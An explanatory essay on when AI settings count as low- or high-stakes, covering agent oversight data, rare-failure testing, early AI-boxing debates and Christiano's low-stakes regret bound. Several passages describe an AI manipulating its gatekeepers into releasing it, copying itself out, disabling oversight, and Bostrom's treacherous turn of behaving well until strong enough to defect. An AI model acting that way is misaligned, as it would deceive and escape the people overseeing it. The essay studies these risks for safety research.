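# The argument that highly capable agents turn nearly every setting into a high-stakes one

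## What makes a setting low-stakes or high-stakes

AI safety researchers call a setting low-stakes when no small number of an AI system's decisions can do serious harm before people correct the system, and high-stakes when one or a few actions can do unacceptable harm before correction is possible. The distinction comes from work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the difference as one between needing good average performance and needing to avoid the worst failures. Researchers disagree about how many low-stakes settings will remain as AI systems grow more capable, and some expect almost none.

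Most of the dispute is about agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. An agent's output can itself be an action, whereas a chatbot without tools produces text that a person then decides how to use.

Oversight is anything that lets people monitor an agent and intervene. They can approve each action beforehand, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, and they tend to move towards the second approach as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that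 people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. That is sensible if someone can still undo a mistake after noticing it.

Retraining is the other means of correction. A modern AI model is a large network of connections, each with a strength set by a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers can continue this after release by collecting cases the model got wrong, attaching the right answers and training it further. This changes how the model behaves in future but doesn't undo the mistakes it has already made.

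### One agent, two jobs

Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer messages a day and has an AI agent label each one (billing, returns, technical fault) to send it to the right team. The agent mislabels 1% of them, so a hundred messages a day go to the wrong team. Staff there forward them to the right one, which leaves a record of the correct label. At the end of the week, the developers retrain the model on 700 corrections. The company has lost some staff time, and some customers have waited longer than they should. No single error did much harm, and none would have done much more if the agent had picked the worst available label.

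The setting stays low-stakes even if the agent starts making many more errors. If the company launches a new product, the agent will meet messages unlike the ones in its training, a difference researchers call a distribution shift. Its error rate might jump to 20%, and it would then mishandle 2,000 messages a day until the next retraining. That would be a bad week, but the company could recover from it.

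If the company then lets the same agent pay refunds by bank transfer, with no upper limit and no way to recall the money, the stakes rise even though the model and its 1% error rate stay the same. Most of the hundred daily errors may still be trivial, such as paying $30 when the company owed $25. But one of them could send the company's entire cash balance to a stranger who worded the request persuasively. Retraining on that example would make the agent less likely to repeat the error, but it would not recover the money.

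It is tempting to conclude that irreversible actions are what make a setting high-stakes, and this is not quite right. Cap each transfer at $5 and the agent could pay all 10,000 of the day's correspondents wrongly, irreversibly, and cost the company $50,000 before anyone looked at the accounts. A firm of that size can survive this. The stakes depend on leverage, meaning how much one action can change the outcome, and on how many actions the agent takes before retraining can alter its behaviour. (The formal definition, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate, multiplies these two quantities and asks that the product be small next to the total value at stake.)

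Real agents mostly do things closer to sorting than to unlimited payment. Anthropic studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. It found that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, and one of Anthropic's examples of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which is usually harmless. These numbers are limited evidence, partly because Claude did the classifying. It looked at each call in isolation, so a run of individually harmless steps that added up to something serious would not show. The numbers also describe what people had agents do in late 2025 and early 2026, not what those agents could have done.

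In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare.

Their scoring shows nicely how an average can hide the stakes. They define an agent's safety as

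safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

with severity running from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one. Take an agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks, and another that commits a severe one in 2.5% of tasks. Both score 0.975. For sorting messages one might well prefer the second agent, which errs less often; for moving money it would be a terrible choice. Rabanser and colleagues see the danger, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

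### Why good averages are easier to get than the absence of disasters

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to improve its average performance across all the training examples. An error that occurs once in a hundred million cases barely affects that average, and it probably never occurs during training, so there is nothing to correct. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the point that training for average performance can leave the probability of rare, very harmful events more or less uncontrolled.

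Rare, ruinous errors are also harder to check for than frequent, minor ones. To learn that the sorting agent errs about 1% of the time, the company can have someone read a few thousand labelled messages and count the mistakes. But if the payment agent makes a ruinous transfer once in 100,000 decisions on average, a test of several thousand cases would almost certainly find no failures. At 10,000 decisions a day, it would still have about a 63% chance of ruining the company within ten days.

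Even very large tests may not rule out dangerous failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on templates of school mathematics problems, with an evaluation size of one million. When a model made no errors, the results were still statistically consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.3 in a million. At that rate, the payment agent would cause a disaster roughly every nineteen days. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), simple sampling becomes computationally infeasible for failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Safety engineers do care about rates that low. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three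 billion trials without a failure.

All of this assumes that the tester knows what to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, study failures that nobody has seen yet. Developers can fix a known failure, such as an agent deleting a database, but other kinds may remain however long they test. The problem is like estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist finds will belong to a new species. Their method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure, and developers can use it to determine when that bound has dropped below a chosen threshold. This guarantee covers how often new failures occur but not how bad they are, so a threshold of one in a thousand would be more than strict enough for the sorting agent but reckless for the payment agent.

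An agent may also behave differently after release than it did in testing. A distribution shift can make a rare failure common, and people sometimes cause the shift on purpose by searching for inputs that trigger the failure. The Alignment Research Center adds that an intelligent system might avoid acting catastrophically whenever it detects signs of training and behave otherwise later. Most of this is tolerable for the sorting agent, because the developers can notice the misplaced messages and retrain it, whereas the payment agent has to be right the first time it is used.

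The worst-case requirement is that an AI never take an unacceptable action. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) gave it an early formal treatment. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, a judge can decide during training whether any imagined episode is catastrophic, but once the agent acts for real there is no time to consult the judge, and one catastrophe counts as immediate failure.

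In theory, the problem is easy with unlimited use of the judge. Developers could search every possible environment for one in which the agent does something catastrophic, train the agent against that case, and repeat until the search finds nothing. But the number of environments grows exponentially, so the practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a person or another AI looks for inputs that make the system fail and the developers train on those inputs. Christiano thought adversarial training could not work on its own. The Alignment Research Center objects that when failures are rare enough, testers find none, and they would get the same result if no failures existed. The Center hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without needing an example of one, though its experiments had not beaten existing sampling methods when it described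 the idea.

### What an agent can reach

So far the payment agent differs from the sorting agent only in its access to the bank. That access is an affordance, a means of acting that the environment provides. Other affordances include a tool, a permission, a network connection, or a human who reads what the agent writes. An agent's capability is what it can find out, plan and carry out when it has the means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of access to cloud accounts and their credentials, which would let an AI system allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Without that access, the system could not use its ability to do either.

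The vocabulary owes a good deal to Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They distinguish three sets of behaviours:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do under any affordances one cares to imagine. A chatbot sitting in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
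- Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. The chatbot in storage has none.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do after getting hold of further affordances from where it stands. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

New affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but don't change its absolute capabilities. A reachable option is an action that an agent can both find and carry out, directly or through intermediate steps, given its capability and affordances.

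The ticket agent can gain reachable options through more access or more ability. If the company gives it more access, as it did with the bank transfers, an agent of the same ability can now lose all the money. Ability can also grow while access stays fixed. Suppose the agent can only attach a label and write a short note for the staff. A weak model uses the note to record that the customer is angry. A much stronger one could write a false but convincing account that leads a clerk to pay out a large refund or hand over a password. Sharkey and colleagues describe a purer case, a system whose only contact with the world is a terminal that researchers read. If it is capable enough, it may manipulate them into connecting it to the internet.

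The definition of stakes concerns what the agent's decisions can do, not whether the agent would do any of this. Sharkey and colleagues call what a system tends to do its propensity. A perfectly honest agent with unlimited power over the company's account is still working in a high-stakes setting.

Capability and access are independent in principle, and Sharkey and colleagues draw them as separate axes. But they warn that access may rise with capability in the most capable systems. Thieves have more reason to steal a very capable system, and such a system is more likely to be able to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Theft or self-copying would give the system access that nobody had decided to grant.

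### The dispute, and what hangs on it

Critics of alignment plans that rely on low-stakes settings claim that such settings disappear as agents become more capable. They say a capable enough agent could use even narrow access to seize resources, disable its oversight or cause some other loss that retraining cannot repair.

The main reply is that the stakes depend at least as much on an agent's access and the defences around it as on its ability. On this view, a very capable agent with few tools and well-secured surroundings may still be unable to do serious harm with any single action or short series of actions.

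If the critics are right, average-case training is not enough for any job that a highly capable agent might do, even a dull one. The worst-case requirement would apply everywhere, so the message sorter would need the same evidence of safety as the agent with the bank account. That evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The critics' argument would also undermine plans like that of Buhl and colleagues, which need a setting where a few bad outputs are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues accept that a small fraction of a system's outputs will be misaligned, and rely on continued training during use to keep that fraction small.

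## Early disputes over confining a capable AI, up to 2020

The most direct way to keep an AI in a low-stakes setting is to cut off its access to the outside world. Philosophers and AI researchers argued about this well before anyone had built an agent capable enough to need confining. They had two main proposals. One was to run the AI on a sealed system, a "box", with no network connection and no machines to control. The other was to build an oracle, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define in *Thinking inside the box* as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions.

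Part of the case for oracles was that the alternatives looked worse. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list post from about 2005, Nick Bostrom conceded that an unwise user might ask an oracle dangerous questions. But he thought such a user would otherwise presumably build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly, whereas a wise user could ask questions that made later steps safer. This argument requires only that an oracle be safer than whatever people would build instead, not that it be safe. In 2012, Bostrom and his co-authors found that even this narrow design presented considerable challenges.

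An oracle has no tools in the ordinary sense, but it can still affect the world through the person who reads its answers. Much of the early dispute was about how much a very capable AI could do through that person alone.

### The human reader as an output channel

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful early version of the objection. He discusses an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same. He suggests creating the first such systems inside a simulated world, where they can act freely without affecting ours, and studying them before deciding whether to give them more access. He calls the ideal case, in which nothing could get out of the simulation, a leakproof singularity.

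He then argues that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that nobody can observe is useless, and once people observe it, information passes from its world into theirs and affects them. The developers will also presumably have some way of giving the AI more access, and many of the benefits they hope for may depend on doing so. The AI therefore doesn't need to break out if it can give them a reason to let it out, and a system that could cure diseases would have attractive reasons to offer.

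Chalmers thinks that banning conversation doesn't solve the problem. A far-superhuman AI with access to human texts could work out a good deal about human psychology, then behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. He concludes that a leakproof design must also keep out information about people. The designers would have to remove even hints that the simulated world was designed, and he doubts they would find them all.

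Chalmers had little evidence beyond the reasoning. He cited informal games run by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. If anything, such games would understate the danger, because the player had only human powers of persuasion.

It is hard to dispute Chalmers's premise that a useful AI must affect somebody, but this falls well short of showing that the AI can have any effect it chooses. An oracle might, for example, answer one yes-or-no question a day for a mathematician who wants to know which conjectures are worth her time. Information would leak out and change her plans, but it is far from obvious that 365 one-word answers a year would let any mind, however capable, talk her into connecting it to the internet. Chalmers's conclusion is much more plausible for an AI that can write whatever it likes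 to people with the power to release it. How much effect an answer can have depends on its length and on what the reader can do with it, and his argument specifies neither.

He thought confinement was hopeless for a superintelligence, but he still expected it to work at least for a while on early systems. He also considered it almost certainly safer than giving them bodies in the physical world, so both sides of the later dispute could find support in his paper.

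### Capability control and the treacherous turn

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classes boxing as a capability control method, one that restricts what an AI can do. The other such methods are incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals; stunting, which limits its abilities or information; and tripwires, which test for dangerous activity and shut the system down if they detect it. Bostrom uses "capability" more broadly than the previous section does, since boxing removes affordances and can leave the AI's ability unchanged. He contrasts these methods with motivation selection, which tries to shape the AI's goals.

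In a commentary on the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher explains that either kind of control has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent. After that, the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it would succeed if it tried to take control from humanity.

Bostrom thought capability control was useful early in development but not for long afterwards. In an interview excerpted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said people could not expect to keep a superintelligence bottled up "forever, or even for a short time", partly because it might trick its human gatekeepers. Carlsmith later summarised the worry in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, writing that a superintelligence would have strategies too varied and sophisticated for people to block.

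Bostrom's other argument undermines Chalmers's main use for a box, which was to watch an AI before trusting it. Suppose developers keep an AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and let it out once it has behaved well for long enough. While the AI is weak, misbehaving would only get it corrected or shut down, so an AI with goals its developers would reject does best by cooperating. As it grows more intelligent, it cooperates more convincingly and the test results improve. It stops cooperating when it is strong enough to pursue its own goals successfully, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide by Katja Grace, summarises his argument as implying that developers cannot rely on observing an AI's behaviour.

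Low-stakes settings rely on retraining, but an AI planning a treacherous turn gives its developers no misbehaviour to train on until it is too late. Taken strictly, however, the argument implies that no amount of good behaviour is evidence of good intentions, so developers could not use behavioural tests to show that even a perfectly safe system is safe. It also assumes that the AI has something to gain from getting out.

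### A design that removes the incentive

Chalmers makes the same assumption explicitly when he says that a superintelligence will almost certainly escape *if it wants to*. The strongest formal reply of the period, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), addresses that condition. It describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that has, in the long run, no reason to seek power outside its box.

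BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward, a number expressing how satisfied people are with it. A capable enough learner of the usual kind could get more reward than its task offers by taking over the world, neutralising anyone who might interfere, and giving itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. More generally, the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals are likely to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. BoMAI is meant to be an exception to this thesis.

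The design works like this:

1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. While the door is shut, no information can leave the room.
2. Work proceeds in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator enters a text of limited length and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. Every remaining step gets a reward of 0. A time limit ensures that no episode goes on forever.
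4. The operator can then leave. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door locks again.
5. When the agent chooses its actions, it counts only the rewards of the current episode.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent persuades the operator to leave after step 40. It can then earn at most 40, instead of a possible 100. Its rewards for the episode are fixed before it could have any power outside, so nothing the operator does after leaving can raise that total, even if he gives the agent control of every computer on Earth.

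The sealed room and the short horizon depend on each other. If the agent sought rewards in later episodes, it would have a reason to send the operator out to do things that increased them, and a perfect seal during each episode would not prevent this. If the agent had the short horizon but also an internet connection, it might interfere with its rewards before the episode ended. The room delays outside effects until after the episode, when they can no longer change the rewards the agent seeks, so the design limits the agent's incentive to affect the outside world as well as its access to it.

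Most of Chalmers's point about output channels also applies to this design, since the operator reads whatever the agent writes and might well be manipulated by it. Cohen and colleagues say outright that having a human in the loop is not a safety measure. The human is there because some tasks, such as producing a good argument, need a person to judge the result. The agent may have reason to manipulate the operator into giving it higher rewards, but it has no reason to manipulate him into doing anything in particular in the outside world.

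### The theorem and its assumptions

The agent has to learn what will pay off, so its behavior depends on its beliefs rather than on the actual payoffs described so far. BoMAI considers many models of how the world works, updates their probabilities with experience and plans using whichever is most probable at the start of the episode.

An agent's model of its reward can be wrong and still fit all the evidence. The agent might model its reward as the number the operator enters, or as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models have predicted every reward correctly. But an agent that believed the second would have a reason to influence the outside world.

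Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the prior, the probability each model has before the agent sees any evidence. They make it proportional to

β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of memory cells a model can use to work out what happens during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Between episodes, memory is unlimited. A model can therefore treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and catch up on it afterwards, which should take fewer cells than tracking the room and the outside world together.

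They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. Their safety theorem is then

probability(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

In principle, designers could get any level of confidence short of certainty by making the memory penalty severe enough. The agent sometimes hands control to a human mentor while it learns, and it would still be useful, because a companion theorem shows that in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better. They argue that an omniscient version would carry on with its task even when it could see exactly how to take over.

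All this assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and that the mentor's true way of acting is among the policies it considers. Guaranteeing this takes an enormous collection of models, and the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" and offer it as a guide for designing practical systems later.

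The most doubtful assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer an intuitive argument and some preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. Successful neural networks tended to be wider for tasks with more variables, but the pattern is loose. The networks for two walking tasks with 24 variables each had widths of 400 and 1,600. They present this as a sign that the assumption can be tested, and ten toy problems can't support a much stronger claim.

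The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer and that the room is sealed as well as the design requires. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them, a Faraday cage to block radio signals, and explosives that destroy the apparatus if a pressure sensor detects a breach. They think a nation or a large company could afford it. Their argument that no information would escape relies on assumptions about physics that are easier to accept than the one about memory, for instance that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes.

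Even if every assumption holds, the theorem allows any finite number of episodes in which the agent plans with a model that isn't benign, and it gives no date by which they end. This gap matters a great deal in a high-stakes setting, where one such episode might be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the agent will learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but it is not part of the proof. The idea is also difficult to apply to modern AI, because BoMAI's short horizon is written into the algorithm, whereas a neural network that developers reward one episode at a time may not end up optimizing only for the current episode.

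### What confinement was supposed to achieve

An agent with no goals outside its room can still give bad advice. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI is rewarded for convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can spot errors. They don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can find the faulty answer, learn from it and try again, as they do with current systems. They describe this as a regime where "we can tinker until it works".

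This is very close to the idea of a low-stakes setting, but the paper doesn't show that the sealed room provides one. Suppose the operator asks for a cancer drug and gets a convincing but wrong answer. If a laboratory tries the drug on mice, it loses some time and some mice. If a health service gives the drug to a million patients, the mistake may kill people before anyone finds it, even though the room, the agent and its incentives are the same.

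By 2020 researchers had detailed arguments about whether a confined AI could escape and whether it would have any reason to. They had no agreed way to say how much harm a single answer could do, or how many answers people could act on before they corrected the system, so nobody could say when a confined AI was in a low-stakes setting. The same question applies to a 2025 proposal to keep AI systems in an offline datacentre.

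## The 2021 definition of low stakes and its regret bound

In April 2021, Paul Christiano proposed a definition of a low-stakes setting that includes both missing quantities, the harm one decision can do and the number of decisions an AI makes before people can correct it. He wanted the definition for his research on outer alignment, which means finding an objective that captures what people want. Alignment researchers often distinguish this from inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system pursues that objective. Christiano thought "find a good objective" was too vague a goal and might hide important difficulties.

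He therefore split alignment roughly into getting good results when stakes are low and handling catastrophes. He started with the low-stakes problem because he could define it precisely and did not yet know how to define the other. Solving it would be progress on alignment, and anyone who got stuck on it would have got stuck on the full problem anyway. He also expected the work to help with catastrophes. A good objective probably has to draw on what the model knows, and drawing on that knowledge would also help catch a model that knows it is about to do something terrible.

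Informally, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is demanding because it covers all the AI systems in the world. Together they must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from humans. If they try, retraining has to change their behaviour before anything irreversibly bad happens.

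In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano explained that under this condition developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because they can constantly retrain the system as it acts. The condition also makes Bostrom's treacherous turn much less of a threat, because an AI that behaves well while it waits for a decisive moment gains little if no such moment comes.

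### The formal definition

Suppose an AI receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and answers with outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T], so that T is the total number of decisions. The definition uses three more quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step.
- ρ, the single-decision stake, is a bound on the difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between any two outputs the AI could choose at a step.
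- k, the retraining latency, is the number of decisions it takes for training to catch up. Developers can train the AI on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. With k = 1, the AI learns from each decision before it makes the next.

An AI meets Christiano's low-stakes goal if its total utility falls short of what an aligned model would get by no more than O(ρk√T), where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The product ρk is the most damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. Christiano calls the goal low-stakes because the bound is only meaningful when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

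U[t](y) assumes that the AI behaves perfectly after step t, so that it measures only the consequences of the decision made at that step. An AI that needs correcting is unlikely to behave that way in practice. If the payment agent sends the company's whole balance to a stranger at step 1, U[1] for that output is lower by the entire balance, even though the company may not miss a payroll until the end of the month. The agent can't lose any more money at step 2, because the account is already empty.

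The bound ρ also has to hold in every situation the AI can bring about. Suppose a bank's alarm would stop any large theft, and the agent first switches off the alarm and then empties the account. The first output does almost no harm by the measure of U, because an aligned system taking over at that point would switch the alarm back on. But with the alarm off, the second output can lose everything, so ρ is the whole balance. Splitting a disaster into two steps doesn't make it low-stakes. (Whether ρ also depends on how capable the agent is became a dispute in its own right.)

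The robotics researchers Ross and Bagnell had already used almost the same device in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) to train a system to imitate an expert. Some earlier methods counted every disagreement with the expert equally. With those methods, a car learning to drive near a cliff may learn to drive straight off, because the expert just goes straight from then on and is very easy to imitate. Ross and Bagnell's algorithm instead interrupts the learner at a random moment, tries an action, hands control to the expert and records the total penalty from there, so the penalty for driving off the cliff reflects how bad it is.

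Ross and Bagnell also describe a case where this fails, and the same problem affects U. A short road to the goal runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the short road, but no policy available to the learner can. Because the learner judges each road by how well the expert would drive it, it chooses the short road and eventually falls off. U rests on the same kind of optimistic assumption, that an aligned model will make the later decisions, so it is a sensible guide only if training can produce something close to that model.

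### Deriving the bound

Christiano gives the argument for k = 1. Let M[t] be the actual model at step t and y[t] its output. Let M*[t] be an aligned model that is competitive with M[t], and y*[t] the output it would give. Regret is the utility an aligned system would have obtained minus the utility actually obtained.

An aligned system that made every decision would get U[1](y*[1]). The actual utility is U[T](y[T]), because by the last step all the outputs are the actual ones. So

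regret = U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]).

The next step uses the odd definition of U:

U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]).

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the actual model decides up to step t and an aligned one decides everything afterwards. (The two are equal on average, since chance events between the steps can improve or worsen the prospects.)

Now add up the gaps between the aligned output and the actual output at every step:

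(U[1](y*[1]) − U[1](y[1])) + (U[2](y*[2]) − U[2](y[2])) + … + (U[T](y*[T]) − U[T](y[T])).

The second term in each bracket cancels the first term in the next, leaving U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]), which is the regret. Suppose an aligned system would get 100 units over three decisions. The actual model's first output reduces its prospects from 100 to 96, its second leaves them at 96, and its third reduces them to 89. The regret is 4 + 0 + 7 = 11.

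This turns a question about long-run consequences into a series of one-step questions about how much worse each output is than the aligned one. Online learning theory studies problems like this, in which a learner repeatedly makes a decision, finds out its loss and adjusts. The learner's regret is usually its total loss minus that of the best single choice in hindsight. For convex losses, the best regret guarantee any learner can have grows in proportion to √T, as Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) recall in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*. If one decision can change the utility by at most ρ, that gives O(ρ√T), which is Christiano's bound for k = 1. He thought larger values of k worked in basically the same way.

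The square root comes from how long it takes to tell two policies apart. If they differ by ε per decision and the results are noisy, it takes roughly 1/ε² decisions to tell which is better. Until then, the learner may lose ε on each decision. The worst case is a difference of about 1/√T, which is just small enough to go undetected for all T decisions, so the total loss is about √T. Total regret therefore keeps growing, but the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. With a hundred times as many decisions, the total is ten times larger and the average is a tenth of what it was.

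### A worked example

Set the unknown constant to 1 and suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions worth 100 units each, for a total of 1,000,000. One decision can change the outcome by at most ρ = 10, and retraining takes k = 100 decisions to catch up. The bound is then

ρk√T = 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000,

so the AI should lose no more than 10% of the total value compared with an aligned system. If one decision can cost 100 units instead of 10, the bound rises to 1,000,000. That is everything, and the bound guarantees nothing. Yet ρk is still only 10,000, or 1% of the total. Having ρk small next to the total value is therefore necessary for a useful bound but not sufficient. It has to be small even after multiplying by √T.

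The 10% limit would hold even if the AI never learned anything, because if each decision loses at most 10 units, 10,000 decisions lose at most 100,000. The learning guarantee improves on this only when T is larger than k², which here means more than 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, it limits the loss to 1% of the total, while the limit without learning is still 10%.

The theory of delayed feedback gives a better bound. For convex losses, Qiu and colleagues report a regret of about √(T + total delay). In the example, feedback on each decision arrives 99 steps late, so the total delay is about 99T and the bound becomes ρ√(kT), or 10,000. That is 1% of the value instead of 10%, and even with ρ = 100 the bound is only 10%.

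Imagining 100 separate learners taking turns is one way to see where this comes from. Each makes 100 of the 10,000 decisions and gets its feedback before its next turn, so it faces no delay. Its regret is 10 × √100 = 100, and the hundred learners together have a regret of 10,000. Christiano's definition still works with the better formula, but latency is less damaging than he allowed. Quadrupling k only doubles the bound, whereas quadrupling ρ quadruples it.

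How much delay increases regret depends on how the inputs are generated. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems, where the inputs can change in the worst possible way, but only adds to it when the inputs come from a fixed random process. An AI whose surroundings keep changing, perhaps partly because of its own actions, is closer to the adversarial case, which is also where developers most need retraining to work.

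### Why the proof doesn't cover neural networks

Christiano's argument uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its loss. This method has a √T guarantee when the loss is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point leads towards the lowest point, with no other dips to get stuck in. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so the proof doesn't apply to the systems that the definition is about.

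Christiano admits this and gives a heuristic answer. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best model training can find. He argues that any satisfactory alignment method already has to come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is basically what the regret bound requires.

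Measuring regret against the best aligned model that training can find is reasonable for comparing two AI systems, but a developer deciding whether to replace human clerks with an AI wants to know how the AI compares with the clerks. If that best model is poor, a guarantee of low regret relative to it is of little use to the developer.

The proof also leaves open how to handle an aligned model M*[t] that can change from step to step, since standard regret compares the learner with one fixed model. Christiano thought similar methods would handle this, or that it would be enough to compare the AI with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training.

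His optimism has some formal support. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) shows that no deterministic algorithm can make average regret vanish for non-convex losses in general, and that minimising regret is computationally hard. But it also shows that a randomised algorithm can achieve a total regret proportional to √T if it can use a procedure that nearly minimises the loss over past data. At every step, the algorithm adds random noise to the past losses and finds the best choice under that noise. Suggala and Netrapalli think assuming such a procedure is reasonable because gradient descent seems to find approximately optimal solutions for neural networks in practice.

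So the square-root bound can hold without convexity, though its constant may be enormous. The general bound grows with d^(3/2), where d is the number of quantities the learner adjusts. For a small network with a million weights, that factor is a billion. Ignoring the other constants, the bound guarantees average regret below 1 only after about 10¹⁸ decisions. Real networks may learn far faster than this worst case, but then we would be trusting them mainly because of experience, not the theorem.

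Christiano said he would revise his view if experiments suggested that online bounds were a problem, and that the ones he knew of fitted the theory. Some later experiments are less encouraging. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder, but networks that got up to 88% right on early tasks were doing little or no better than a linear model by the 2,000th. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after about three million steps.

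This loss of plasticity casts doubt on the assumption that average regret keeps shrinking, because more corrections won't help if a system gradually becomes unable to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same effect in language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters. Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so scale alone is unlikely to prevent it.

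These models are tiny by current standards, and Dohare and colleagues also found remedies. One was to reset a small fraction of little-used units at each step, which preserved the ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. Developers can also train a new model from scratch on the old and new data together, as they usually do when there is a lot of new data. For a large language model, that takes time and can cost millions of dollars. An AI that keeps working in the meantime makes more decisions before anyone corrects it, which increases k.

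### Mistakes that end the game

The bound becomes useful over a long run only if no single mistake can destroy all the value that would have come after it. Christiano observes that the allowed loss grows more slowly than T, so it eventually becomes small compared with the total value if the AI is used for long enough. This is true if ρ stays the same as T grows. But if one mistake can destroy all later value, then making it early in a run of 10,000 decisions worth 100 units each destroys about 1,000,000 units. In a run of a million such decisions, it destroys about 100,000,000. In this case ρ grows in proportion to T, and using the AI for longer never makes the bound useful.

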